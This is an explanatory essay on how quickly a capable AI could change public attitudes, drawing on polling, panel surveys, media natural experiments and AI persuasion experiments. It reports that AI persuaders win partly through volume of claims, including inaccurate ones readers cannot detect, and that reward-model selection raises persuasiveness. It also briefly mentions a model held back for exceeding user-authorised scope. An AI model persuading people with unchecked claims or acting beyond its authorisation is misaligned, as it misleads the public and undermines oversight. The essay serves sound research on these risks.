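# How quickly a highly capable AI could change social attitudes after deployment

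## What the question is and how an answer is measured

The speed of social change after an AI deployment is the time between the release of an AI system and a lasting change in what a population believes, approves of and treats as normal. People who work on AI safety and governance care about this interval because it is the time available to notice the change and respond. If attitudes change over decades, schools, newspapers and legislatures can react while the change is happening. A change that took a few weeks would be over before most surveys detected it.

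Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), an early source of the question, counted social manipulation among the abilities that could give a machine power over people. In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), Kokotajlo raised the concern about systems well short of superintelligence, though he expected persuasion tools to improve gradually and defences to improve with them. Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) also addressed the subject. The extreme case, a hypothesised ability to persuade far better than the best humans, is usually called superpersuasion.

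Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that in text conversations, the best AI systems of 2026 already shift people's views more than champion debaters do. Their performance on other work is uneven. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. But when Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks at the research group Epoch AI for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met the group's standard for an employee. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

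### What exactly changes

"Society changed its mind" can mean several things, and a study of landlords helps distinguish them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes the study, which Dawes published in 1974. All the landlords said they would rent an apartment to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only 50% of other landlords would.

When one of these landlords reads the couple's application alone, her view of letting the flat to them is a private attitude, meaning a lasting favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something. Nobody can observe it directly, so researchers infer it from survey answers.

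Her answer to the interviewer is a stated opinion, which will often match her attitude but doesn't have to. A mismatch would allow a less flattering reading of Dawes's numbers. If half of the landlords would have refused the couple but didn't want to admit it, their guess about other landlords was accurate.

Her beliefs about the other landlords are part of a social norm, a shared expectation about what people do and what others approve of. *Norms in the Wild*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, summarises the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which a norm is a rule that people prefer to follow only if they expect others to follow it and, for a social norm proper, expect others to think they should. This condition separates norms from common habits such as cleaning one's teeth, which people do whether or not they expect others to, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points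 out. A landlord who has nothing against the couple may still turn them away if she thinks other landlords would, and would think less of her for not doing so.

Another category is social arrangements, such as laws and family patterns. Here that could be a statute that allows or forbids the refusal, a standard lease with a line for the tenant's spouse, or the number of couples who live together without marrying.

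These things change at different speeds, for different reasons. An attitude belongs to one person, and a single conversation can shift it, at least for a while. How easily it shifts depends on how deeply it is held. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) gives the order social psychologists commonly use, from most to least stable: values, beliefs, attitudes, opinions and intentions. (The paper's own experiment put language models, not people, under peer pressure, so the older literature it draws on is more relevant here.) On this ordering, the landlord could come to accept unmarried tenants quite quickly and still keep her views on marriage for life. The ordering need not always hold, though. The paper also mentions research on cognitive dissonance in which preferences follow from behaviour. A landlord who has been legally obliged to let flats to unmarried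 couples for ten years may come to approve of it.

A stated opinion can change faster than any attitude, since a different audience may be enough to change it. Norms are harder to predict. If Dawes's landlords were honest, each privately accepted the couple but wrongly believed that many others did not, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. A norm can then outlast the attitudes that once supported it, because nobody sees that the support has gone. It can also collapse quickly, because the landlords don't need to be persuaded, only to find out what the others think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives smoking in public without asking permission as an example of a behavior that was quickly becoming unacceptable, and describes such sudden changes as poorly understood. A harmful norm can also persist, as corruption can even when it brings a society close to collapse.

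Arrangements usually change last, because a statute needs drafting, votes and often court cases, and a family pattern changes only as fast as people reach the age at which they marry, move in together or have children. Some of that change comes from cohort replacement, in which a population's average view moves without anyone changing their mind, because older people die and younger people with other views become adults. But a parliament can also legislate ahead of public opinion, in which case the law changes first and attitudes may or may not follow.

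### The stages between release and a changed society

Five stages lie between an AI system and a changed society: capability, reach, change in individuals, spread between people, and change in institutions.

Capability is what the system can do when somebody uses it. For persuasion, this includes the quality of its arguments and its throughput, which is how much text it can produce in a given time. Capability doesn't affect anyone outside the laboratory until the system is released. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that in late September 2026 OpenAI held back a model named GPT-6.1 Astra because it wasn't good enough at staying within the scope of what users had authorised. The public had no access to that capability until a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November.

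Deployment is when a developer makes a system available to people outside the company, and it rarely happens on a single day. OpenAI introduced its always-on personal agents, called dots, in September 2026 for its Pro subscribers and some business customers. Mediasat reports that subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan, and Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, did not get them until early December. Anyone measuring how long a change took after release has to choose one date from such a series, and the choice can alter the answer by months.

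Reach is the share of a population that has relevant contact with a system in a given period. Counting users can overstate reach, because a person who asks a chatbot to repair a spreadsheet formula is a user but has had no contact that bears on unmarried tenants. It can also understate reach, since people who never open a chatbot still read what chatbots write. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI writes a growing share of social media posts.

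A change in individuals' attitudes has a size and a duration. The size, called the persuasive effect, is the difference in average attitude between people who encountered a persuader and a control group who did not. Retention is the share of that effect still measurable after a stated time. An AI system's ordinary answers can also shift users' views without anyone setting out to persuade them, and this shift is called default influence.

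Spread covers how people then influence each other by arguing, imitating, disapproving and falling silent. Groups sometimes have a tipping point, a share of committed people above which the rest change their behaviour quickly. If a group has a tipping point within reach, a small change in individuals could have a large effect. Otherwise, the change may stay with the people who had the conversations. The last stage is institutions, which include the laws, leases and family patterns in the landlord example.

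The five stages can overlap, so adding together an estimated duration for each would overstate the total time. Reach can still be growing after the first users have changed their minds, and perhaps changed them back. The developer can replace the model partway through, so that people who start in December use a different system from those who started in August. A legislature may act on a forecast before opinion measurably shifts, and a letting agency may rewrite its lease because new software made that easy. When stages overlap, the total time depends mostly on the slowest necessary stage.

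Any step between deployment and a change in social attitudes can also fail. Hackenburg and colleagues decline to predict how their results would affect politics, because they say the effects depend on who gets access to the most persuasive systems, whom they target, and what legal barriers, safeguards and other obstacles stand in the way. That seems right, since an experiment in which every participant has agreed to a conversation can't measure how many people would have one unprompted.

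### Take-off

Take-off is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. It counts as rapid when it takes months or less. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, distinguishes timelines, which concern how long it will be until advanced AI arrives, from take-off speed, which concerns what happens once it has. The chapter calls a take-off "slow" if it takes months or years and "fast" if it takes days or even hours, so a three-month take-off would be slow by its definition but rapid by the one used here.

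A second, more consequential difference is that CeSIA defines take-off speed as how quickly AI systems become dramatically more powerful *and* cause major societal changes. Under that definition, a fast take-off always brings fast social change, so one cannot ask whether society would lag behind AI, which is the interesting question. Defining take-off by ability alone is cleaner. A take-off could then happen entirely inside a laboratory, with no outside users and no effect on anyone's attitudes, and a product could have a billion users without a take-off.

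### Points on a scale and shares of people

Experiments and opinion polls tend to report change in different units, and confusing them is probably the easiest way to get this subject wrong.

In the main experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, participants rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and rated the statement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The persuasive effect is the difference between the average final ratings of the treatment and control groups, in points on the 0 to 100 scale. The comparison with a control group is needed because people's answers drift a little when they are asked the same question twice, even if no one has argued with them.

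Opinion polls more often report the share of people who hold a view. Both units can be called "percentage points", sometimes within one paper. When Hackenburg and colleagues report attitudes, a percentage point is one point on the agreement scale. In their donation experiment, where participants could give away part of a £1 bonus, it is one penny per person. They also report that AI raised the share of people who gave anything by 6.0 points more than professional canvassers did, and there a point is one in every hundred people.

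A hypothetical town of 100 people shows how much the units can differ. Everyone rates the statement "landlords should rent to unmarried couples". Forty people oppose it and rate it 20, twenty are undecided and rate it 50, and forty support it and rate it 80. The average rating is 50. If everyone above 50 counts as a supporter, support is 40%.

| What happens | Average rating | Share who support |
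|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves up by 5 points | 50 → 55 | 40% → 60% |
| Only the supporters move, from 80 to 92.5 | 50 → 55 | 40% → 40% |
| Ten opponents move from 20 to 70 | 50 → 55 | 40% → 50% |
| Only the undecided move, from 50 to 51 | 50 → 50.2 | 40% → 60% |

The average rises by 5 points in each of the top three rows, but the number of new supporters is twenty, zero and ten respectively. A 5-point rise could come from 5% of the town changing sides, with nobody else moving, only if those five people each moved from 0 to 100. In the bottom row, a yes-or-no poll would record a swing of 20 percentage points, although attitudes had hardly changed. How many new supporters a given rise in the average produces depends on the distribution of views, especially how many people are near the middle.

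Hackenburg and colleagues report both measures. Across their first two studies, the AI moved average agreement by 13.9 points relative to the control group. Among people who initially opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to different kinds of human persuader. The 48% is not directly comparable to the 13.9 points because it covers only initial opponents and is a raw share, not a difference from the control group. It may therefore include some people near the midpoint who would have crossed it anyway.

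An experiment measures the effect on people who had the conversation, so the effect on a whole population has to be calculated separately. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a conversation moves people by 10 points, that 30% of adults have one during a year, and that half of the effect remains at the end of the year. The average attitude of all adults is then 10 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.5 points higher than it would have been. This calculation leaves out people passing their changed views on to others, which could add to the figure, and persuasion in the other direction, which could cancel it.

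Instead of building an estimate from parts, a forecaster can start from a reference class, a set of past cases that might show how a new case will go. Past cases of attitude change mostly come from polls, which report shares of people. To compare them with a persuasion experiment, the forecaster has to know or guess how many people were close to the middle when the change began.

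## How fast attitudes have changed without AI

Support for same-sex marriage in the United States is probably the best-documented case of a large and fast change in attitudes. In March 1996, 27% of American adults told the polling company Gallup that the law should recognise marriages between same-sex couples as valid. Gallup (2026) reports that support reached 71% in 2022 and 2023 and stood at 65% in May 2026. Getting from 27% to the peak took 26 years, at an average of 1.7 percentage points a year. (These points are shares of people.)

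Support for same-sex marriage began rising before Gallup first asked about it. ABC News' *How US adults' views on same-sex marriage have changed* reports that only about one adult in ten agreed in 1988 that gay couples should have the right to marry, according to the General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey of Americans. The survey's latest figure is 63%. That is an average rise of about 1.5 points a year, which is similar to Gallup's rate even though the two surveys ask different questions.

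Averages over decades hide a lot of variation. Support for same-sex marriage in Gallup's polls rose by one point a year between 1996 and 2009. It then rose from 40% to 60% in the six years to May 2015, just before the Supreme Court recognised same-sex marriage nationwide. It has fallen since 2023. The Los Angeles Times' *Attitudes toward same-sex marriage and transgender issues are shifting, Gallup poll shows* (2026) attributes most of the fall to Republicans, while the views of Democrats and independents have stayed largely stable. Axios' *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (2026) reports that Republican support was 55% in 2021 and 2022 and is now 37%.

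| What Gallup measured | Period | Change | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for legal same-sex marriage, whole series | 1996–2026 | 27% → 65% | +1.3 |
| The same, up to the peak | 1996–2022 | 27% → 71% | +1.7 |
| The same, fastest six years | 2009–2015 | 40% → 60% | +3.3 |
| The same, recent decline | 2023–2026 | 71% → 65% | −2.0 |
| The same, Republicans only | 2022–2026 | 55% → 37% | −4.5 |
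| Gay or lesbian relations "morally acceptable" | 2001–2026 | 40% → 62% | +0.9 |

Support for same-sex marriage has fallen faster among Republicans than it rose nationally in its fastest years, but the Republican figure has a wider margin of error because Republicans are only part of the sample of 1,001 people. Gallup also interviews different people each year. If Republicans who supported same-sex marriage left the party, support among Republicans would fall even if nobody changed their mind about marriage.

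The last row, from the same interviews, shows a slower change. Moral approval of gay relations rose by less than a point a year over the whole period, partly because it dropped from 71% to 64% between May 2022 and May 2023 and has not recovered. Opinion on interracial marriage changed at roughly the same pace as opinion on same-sex marriage. Kiley and Vaisey (2020) note in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* that over 40% of US adults supported a law against interracial marriage in 1972, and that three decades later so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. That is a fall of no more than about 1.4 points a year.

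Some attitudes change abruptly because of an event. Barack Obama succeeded George W. Bush as president in January 2009, between two rounds of General Social Survey interviews with the same people. Of the 183 questions that Kiley and Vaisey examined, confidence in the leadership of the executive branch showed the most lasting change. People's 2010 answers were very useful for predicting their 2012 answers, while their 2008 answers were almost useless. But respondents may not have changed much, since the question now referred to a different president. Attitudes to AI itself could jump in the same way after a major release, because people would be judging different technology.

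Polls can also jump without any obvious event. In one set of Gallup polls, support for same-sex marriage rose from 28% to 39% within six weeks in the spring of 2005. The same polls show a fall from 39% to 31% between June and December 2003. That fall may have been a reaction to the ruling in favour of same-sex marriage by the highest court in Massachusetts that November, but the 2005 rise makes it hard to be confident that any event caused the earlier fall.

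Comparisons between different polls are even less reliable. In May 2004, Gallup asked about same-sex marriage after other questions on gay rights, and 42% were in favour. In July, it asked without those questions first, and 32% were. Results also differ between pollsters. Christian Today's *Poll shows drop in support for same-sex marriage in the US* reports that an Economist/YouGov poll in July 2026 found only 54% support, with 13% unsure. Only 3% had no opinion in Gallup's May poll. Comparing an earlier Gallup figure with a later YouGov one would wrongly suggest that support had collapsed.

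Sampling error limits how soon polls can detect a real change. Gallup's margin of error is ±4 points for one poll, and therefore nearly ±6 for the difference between two polls of that size. An attitude changing by 2 points a year, which is fast by historical standards, would take almost three years to exceed that margin. Larger or more frequent polls would detect the change sooner, but nobody runs them on most subjects.

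### Replacement and changed minds

A national trend combines cohort replacement with people changing their minds. The yearly contribution of replacement is simple to calculate:

yearly change = share of adults replaced × (support among newcomers − support among leavers)

Support for a policy can rise without anyone changing their mind, because new adults replace people who die. Suppose that each year in a country of 1,000 adults, 20 die and 20 young people turn 18. If 30% of those who die supported the policy and 70% of the new adults do, the country loses 6 supporters and gains 14. Support rises by 0.8 percentage points, which is the 2% of adults replaced multiplied by the 40-point gap between the two groups. After ten years at that rate, support is 8 points higher.

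The 2% is a reasonable approximation. If adult life lasts about 60 years and the population is stable, roughly one adult in 60, or 1.7%, is new each year. The gap between generations varies much more, depending on the issue. In Gallup's May 2026 poll, 78% of people aged 18 to 34 supported same-sex marriage, compared with 52% of those aged 55 and over. At a 2% replacement rate, that 26-point gap would add about half a point a year to overall support. The true contribution is probably somewhat larger, because most people who die are well over 55 and the gap between them and new adults is likely wider.

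Replacing 2% of adults a year could raise support for a policy by at most 2 points a year, even if every newcomer supported it and everyone they replaced had opposed it. Support for same-sex marriage rose faster than that between 2009 and 2015, by 3.3 points a year, which means many adults must have changed their answers. Adults must also have changed their answers during the recent decline. If replacement was still adding half a point a year while total support fell by 2 points a year, people who were already adults moved against same-sex marriage by about 2.5 points a year.

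Replacement therefore cannot produce a large change soon after an AI is released. An AI that shaped the views of every teenager but nobody else would take decades to change the average adult's views. A large shift within a year or two would require many existing adults to change their minds and not change them back.

### Whether adults change their minds for good

Ordinary polls can't show whether that happens often, because they interview new people each time. Kiley and Vaisey instead used three General Social Survey panels conducted between 2006 and 2014. Each panel interviewed the same people three times, about two years apart.

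They compared two accounts of how a person answers the same question repeatedly, which they call active updating and settled dispositions. Under active updating, each answer starts from the previous one and adds whatever the person has experienced since, so a change carries into later answers. Under settled dispositions, each person has a fixed tendency, and events push their answers away from it only temporarily.

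The accounts make different predictions about the third interview. Suppose a woman opposes a policy in 2008 and supports it in 2010. If she has updated, the best guess for 2012 is her latest answer. If her disposition is settled, either answer might have been the odd one out, so the best guess is the average of the two. Kiley and Vaisey put both possibilities into one equation:

expected third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

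Here α is a constant and β measures how predictable people's answers are overall. The important quantity is φ, the weight on the more recent answer. It is 0.5 if people have settled dispositions, and moves towards 1 as they make lasting updates.

For most questions, φ was between 0.5 and 0.6. Of the 183 questions, 75 (about 40%) showed no evidence of lasting change. Most of the others implied that less than 1% of people had made a lasting change, and none implied more than 5%.

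One of Kiley and Vaisey's examples shows how they got such small numbers. They had three answers from each of 2,259 people on whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Between the first and second interviews, 257 people switched. If all of those switches were temporary, about half of the switchers, or 129, should have repeated their second answer at the third interview. Instead, 147 did, and Kiley and Vaisey count the extra 18 as evidence of lasting change. That count may be too low. If people who really changed their minds always keep their new answer, about 37 of the 257 must have done so to bring the total to 147, which is still only 1.6% of the sample.

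Important exceptions included all six questions on gay rights, where individuals' views showed lasting change. Kiley and Vaisey had expected this for gay marriage, because leading Democrats, including Obama, and some Republican leaders came out in favour of it during those years. Support for legalising marijuana also rose considerably, but the panels showed little lasting change in individuals' views, so Kiley and Vaisey conclude that generational replacement explains most of the rise. National opinion might therefore follow a similar trend on both issues, even though many adults changed their minds only about gay rights.

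Lasting change was also more common in behaviour that other people or physical objects help to maintain, such as going to church, socialising at a bar or owning a gun. Where age made a consistent difference, people aged 30 or under usually updated more.

The test cannot distinguish random errors in people's answers from temporary changes, so these errors pull φ towards 0.5. More seriously for this subject, it cannot detect a shift that moves everyone equally. If something permanently raised every respondent's rating by 5 points, the constant α would absorb the rise and φ would not change. A widely used AI system whose answers all leaned the same way might have roughly that effect.

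*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) partly closed this gap by also testing whether the average had moved. It analysed the three panels separately, which gave 536 combinations of question and panel. The settled account fitted better in 71% of them and the updating account in 16%; the rest were inconclusive. A model with no lasting individual change and no change in the average fitted 83% of the combinations acceptably. So opinion on a typical question barely moved in four years, and same-sex marriage is a very unusual case.

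The main objection is that four years is too short. In *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (2023), Lersch used panels from five countries, some of which followed people for decades, and let each person's views follow their own straight line over time. According to Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, 297 of the 428 questions best fitted this gradual-change model, 112 best fitted a model of settled dispositions, and none best fitted active updating as Kiley and Vaisey had defined it. Lersch concluded that adults do change lastingly over their lives.

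The changes were small, though. Edelmann and colleagues estimated an average change of about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years. In the previous section's hypothetical town of 100 people, where ratings have a standard deviation of about 27 points, that would be roughly 2 points in a decade.

Edelmann and colleagues argue that both sides should have asked how much people change, rather than whether they do. Using 609 questions from seven surveys, they set aside random fluctuation and calculated how much of the remaining variation in answers came from individuals changing during the survey, rather than from stable differences between people. Change accounted for a median of 9.4%, and never more than 26%. For more than 80% of the General Social Survey questions, the share was larger among people without a college degree. Kiley and Vaisey are among the paper's authors, so it isn't neutral,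 but its results are compatible with Lersch's. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to call a small change important.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured a 13.9-point effect right after one conversation with an AI, about seven times the hypothetical town's 2 points a decade. A conversation with a very capable AI may be unlike almost anything adults normally encounter, or most of the effect may be the temporary movement that panel surveys find everywhere. We can't tell which from a measurement taken minutes after the conversation.

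### What new media changed

The arrival of a new medium is a closer historical parallel to an AI release than a general trend in opinion. Its effects are hard to isolate because people choose what to watch, and a conservative channel attracts conservatives. Economists have therefore looked for natural experiments, in which a medium reached some places before others for reasons unrelated to residents' views.

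*The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared the change in the Republican share of the presidential vote between 1996 and 2000 across 9,256 American towns with and without Fox News, a conservative cable news channel. Fox News launched in October 1996 and had reached 20% of cable towns by November 2000. Which towns got it depended heavily on the local cable company. One large operator offered it in 32.5% of the towns it served, and another, which had signed a contract later, in only 7.5%. The paper also checked earlier elections, before Fox News existed, and found that voting in the two groups of towns had not been diverging.

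Between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections, Fox News raised the Republican vote share by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in the towns that had the channel. Only about 35% of households nationwide could get it, so the national effect was 0.15 to 0.2 points, or about 200,000 votes. This was a small part of the 3.5-point overall shift in those towns, but the 2000 election was so close that the channel's effect was probably decisive.

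The effect on viewers was much larger than the effect on towns, because most residents didn't watch. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox News convinced 3% to 8% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican, counting anyone who remembers watching in the past week as a viewer. The estimate rises to between 11% and 28% if only people who recorded at least one full half-hour in a viewing diary count. A forecast that uses the Fox News persuasion rate without specifying who counts as a viewer could be several times too high or too low.

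The study measured votes, which are only indirect evidence of attitudes. There is some evidence of a general change in outlook, since the Republican vote also rose by 0.7 points in Senate races, most of which the channel did not cover directly. But turnout rose too, so part of the effect came from getting conservatives to vote, which requires no change of mind. The effect appeared within four years of the launch, but the study's design makes it impossible to tell whether it took a few months or the whole period. The effect had not faded by 2004.

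Cable television in rural India seems to have had larger effects. In *The Power of TV*, Jensen and Oster (2009) followed individuals over three years as cable reached some villages but not others. Within those three years, people in the villages that got cable became less likely to call domestic violence against women acceptable or to prefer sons to daughters. They report that some of these differences were as large as those associated with about five years of education, and that attitudes in these villages moved much closer to those in towns over the same period.

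These were reported attitudes, and a few months of television could teach villagers which answers sound modern to an interviewer. Jensen and Oster also found that more girls enrolled in school and that women had fewer children, mainly because they waited longer between births. Answers meant to impress an interviewer are a less likely explanation for those changes. Cable may also have come first to villages that were already changing, but Jensen and Oster argue that earlier trends do not explain their results.

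Two other well-known studies measured behaviour but not attitudes. *Soap Operas and Fertility*, by La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, compared areas of Brazil that the Globo network reached in different years. Globo's soap operas portrayed families much smaller than real Brazilian ones, and census data covering about two decades showed that women had fewer children in areas that received the channel. Yanagizawa-Drott's *Propaganda and Conflict* examined a Rwandan radio station that encouraged violence against the Tutsi minority before and during the 1994 genocide. Hills blocked the signal in some villages, and participation in the killing was higher in villages that could receive the station and in neighbouring villages.

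In Rwanda the delay was months at most, but the study can't show how much hatred the broadcasts created. They may also have told people who already hated their neighbours that the authorities approved and that others would join in, which would have changed their beliefs about other people rather than their private attitudes.

### A technology that answers back

None of these media could respond to their audience. Fox News broadcast the same programme to committed Democrats and undecided voters, whatever their objections. An AI system can answer each person's objections in their own language, at any time of day. If that matters as much as it appears to, AI could change attitudes more than broadcasting did.

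Evidence from broadcasting might also overstate how quickly AI could change attitudes. Television reached Indian viewers for hours at a time over months, through stories they had chosen for entertainment, while many AI conversations are short and about something else. Villagers who watch the same programme also know that their neighbours have seen it, which can change what they expect others to approve of. A private conversation with a chatbot doesn't give them that knowledge.

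Competition also matters. DellaVigna and Kaplan found a smaller effect in towns with more cable channels. A villager getting cable for the first time had few other ways to see city life, whereas most AI users already have the internet, and many can choose between several AI systems. Some of those systems' effects will cancel out if they lean in different directions, but having a choice protects people less if they all lean the same way.

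Even the direction of an effect can be hard to predict from the type of technology. DellaVigna and Kaplan cite research showing that the spread of radio in the United States between 1920 and 1940 raised voter turnout, while the spread of television between 1940 and 1972 lowered it.

The natural experiments also depended on slow and uneven expansion, which let researchers compare towns that had Fox News with towns that didn't. An AI company can release a system to most of the world on the same day. Researchers would then have no population without access, and would have to compare people who use the system more with people who use it less. Since people choose how much to use it, the self-selection problem would return.

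The choice of cases also introduces bias. People remember same-sex marriage because opinion on it changed so much, and they cite the studies of Fox News and Indian television because those media had effects. Few people write about a channel that changed nothing. DellaVigna and Kaplan found no effect in an earlier draft of their Fox News paper, which might be much less famous if that result had stood. A forecaster who averages only the well-known cases will overestimate how fast most attitudes change.

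Kiley and Vaisey tested 183 questions, nearly every suitable one in the survey, including those on which attitudes did not change. This helps correct for the focus on striking cases such as same-sex marriage, but their list may understate change. The General Social Survey dropped its question on banning interracial marriage once hardly anyone supported a ban, so the data they tested omitted one of the largest changes of the century. Edelmann and colleagues similarly found that individuals tend to change least on the questions that surveys keep asking longest. Attitudes therefore probably change a little faster than the panel surveys suggest, but far more slowly than the case of same-sex marriage suggests.

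## How far one conversation with an AI moves an attitude

Hackenburg and colleagues made the most thorough measurement of how far one conversation can move an attitude. From October 2025 to May 2026, they tested AI systems against human persuaders in four experiments, registering their analysis plans in advance, and analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Three of the experiments measured attitudes to UK policies. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI, and a typical conversation took 14 minutes. The AI's persuasive effect was about 14 points immediately after the conversation, and most of it faded over the following months.

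The human persuaders also moved people, but less. The AI moved people 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public did, and 4.6 points more than debaters who had competed at world championships. The gap with the debaters was 6.0 points if the comparison uses only AI conversations from their own experiment. The debaters had chosen their issues, done research beforehand and practised on about five real participants each, and they were competing for £1,000 bonuses.

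Professional canvassers did no better than the debaters. The 19 canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations with strangers. They received the issues a week in advance and moved participants by 6.9 points, 5.9 fewer than the AI did. Text chat may not suit people who usually work face to face, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that humans might do better in person or on video, although they also cite research in which video had only a small advantage over text. The persuaders and participants were also strangers. A message from a friend or a family doctor might be more persuasive than one from a debater, but we can't tell from these experiments by how much.

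Earlier experiments mostly found a smaller gap in persuasiveness between AI and people. According to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 randomised experiments found no difference between AI and human communicators in their influence on attitudes. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested written messages on 4,955 Americans. GPT-4's ordinary messages moved readers 2 to 3 points further than those of professional political consultants, but only when the messages argued for right-leaning positions, such as support for deportations. The 2026 contest used a different format as well as different models, so AI's larger lead there can't be attributed to progress in AI alone.

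### Length, speed and the number of claims

Talent made little difference among the human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the effects of individual persuaders within a group had a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points, and no individual was more persuasive than the AI. If good and mediocre human persuaders differ so little in a text chat, greater rhetorical skill probably doesn't explain the AI's lead.

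The obvious alternative explanation is that the AI wrote more and faster. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while a debater took a minute and a half to send 54 words. The researchers tested this by limiting the AI to roughly a debater's message length and speed. The models' messages only loosely matched the length requested, so the researchers reset the target every day to correct the overall average. For example, if half of the conversations were finished and messages had averaged 61 words instead of the intended 51, the next day's target would be 41.

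The researchers also gave the debaters a second chance, with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past performance and see what the AI would have written at important moments.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
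| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

The restricted AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive. The restriction reduced the models' effect by around 30%, even though it left their knowledge and reasoning ability intact.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra output matters because it contains more checkable claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 of these per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After controlling for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between AI and human persuaders.

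The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well than the total number of claims, accounting for 75% of the variation. Participants also seemed unable to detect false claims, since the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated with their feeling that their partner had lied or made things up.

The restriction is strong evidence that output matters, because the researchers randomly assigned participants to the restricted or unrestricted AI. The evidence that the number of claims matters is weaker, because nobody randomised that number on its own and the restriction changed both message length and reply speed. A long message that arrives instantly may also give the reader less opportunity to think of objections. Participants' ratings do favour the claims explanation, though. Under the restriction, their ratings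 of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by almost 12 points, while their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7.

Even if claims are the cause, they could work in several ways. Each one might persuade the reader a little more, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular reader cares about. Readers might also treat a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims themselves. The experiments can't separate these explanations.

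The chat software may have exaggerated the human disadvantage. It blocked copying and pasting, and it stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. A real campaigner could paste in a prepared answer full of facts, which would narrow the AI's lead in speed.

### Whether a more capable model persuades more

Forecasting social change requires knowing how the effect grows as AI improves. The best evidence is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues), published in *Science* in December 2025. It tested 19 language models on 707 political issues between December 2024 and May 2025, again with UK adults and a 0–100 scale. The preprint reports 76,977 participants across three studies, while a summary of the journal version gives 42,357. The counts probably differ because many people took part more than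 once.

Participants could leave with their full fee after two turns of conversation, but they stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes, so they weren't talking only for the money. But they had signed up for paid research, and people who would never sign up may react differently.

Larger models were more persuasive, but the gains were small. The researchers measured a model's size by its training compute, the amount of calculation that went into training it, and fitted this relationship:

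extra persuasive effect = 1.59 × log₁₀(how many times more compute)

A model with ten times the compute would therefore move people 1.59 points further, and one with a hundred times would move them about 3.2 points further. If this trend continued indefinitely, which is doubtful, a gain of 10 points would take about two million times more compute, so scaling alone would be a very expensive way to reach superpersuasion.

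Even this modest relationship was clear only among models to which the researchers had given identical further training. Among commercial models, size didn't reliably predict persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved attitudes by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or xAI's Grok-3 (9.1), although both are thought to be considerably larger. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved them by 8.6 points.

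The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size and differ in their post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a product. In a direct comparison, their persuasive effects differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the formula predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute. A routine update could therefore make a company's assistant noticeably more persuasive, perhaps without the company intending it.

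Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade. Training a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations made no clear difference. Another method used a reward model, trained on tens of thousands of conversations to predict belief change. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model selected the one it predicted would change beliefs most. This added 2.3 points to the effect of openly available models. It raised the effect of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

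The gain for commercial models was much smaller, at 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their draft replies were too similar for the choice between them to matter. Training for persuasion may therefore help weak models catch up more than it improves the best ones. If so, the number of organisations that can run a persuasive model could grow faster than the effect of the most persuasive model.

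Personalising a model's arguments with information about the participant, such as their initial opinion, their reasons for it, their age and their party, added only 0.4 points to its persuasive effect on average, and never more than 1. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) similarly found that messages tailored to readers in the United States were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But neither study tested personalisation based on what a personal assistant might learn from a year of someone's emails, which is much more than a few survey answers provide.

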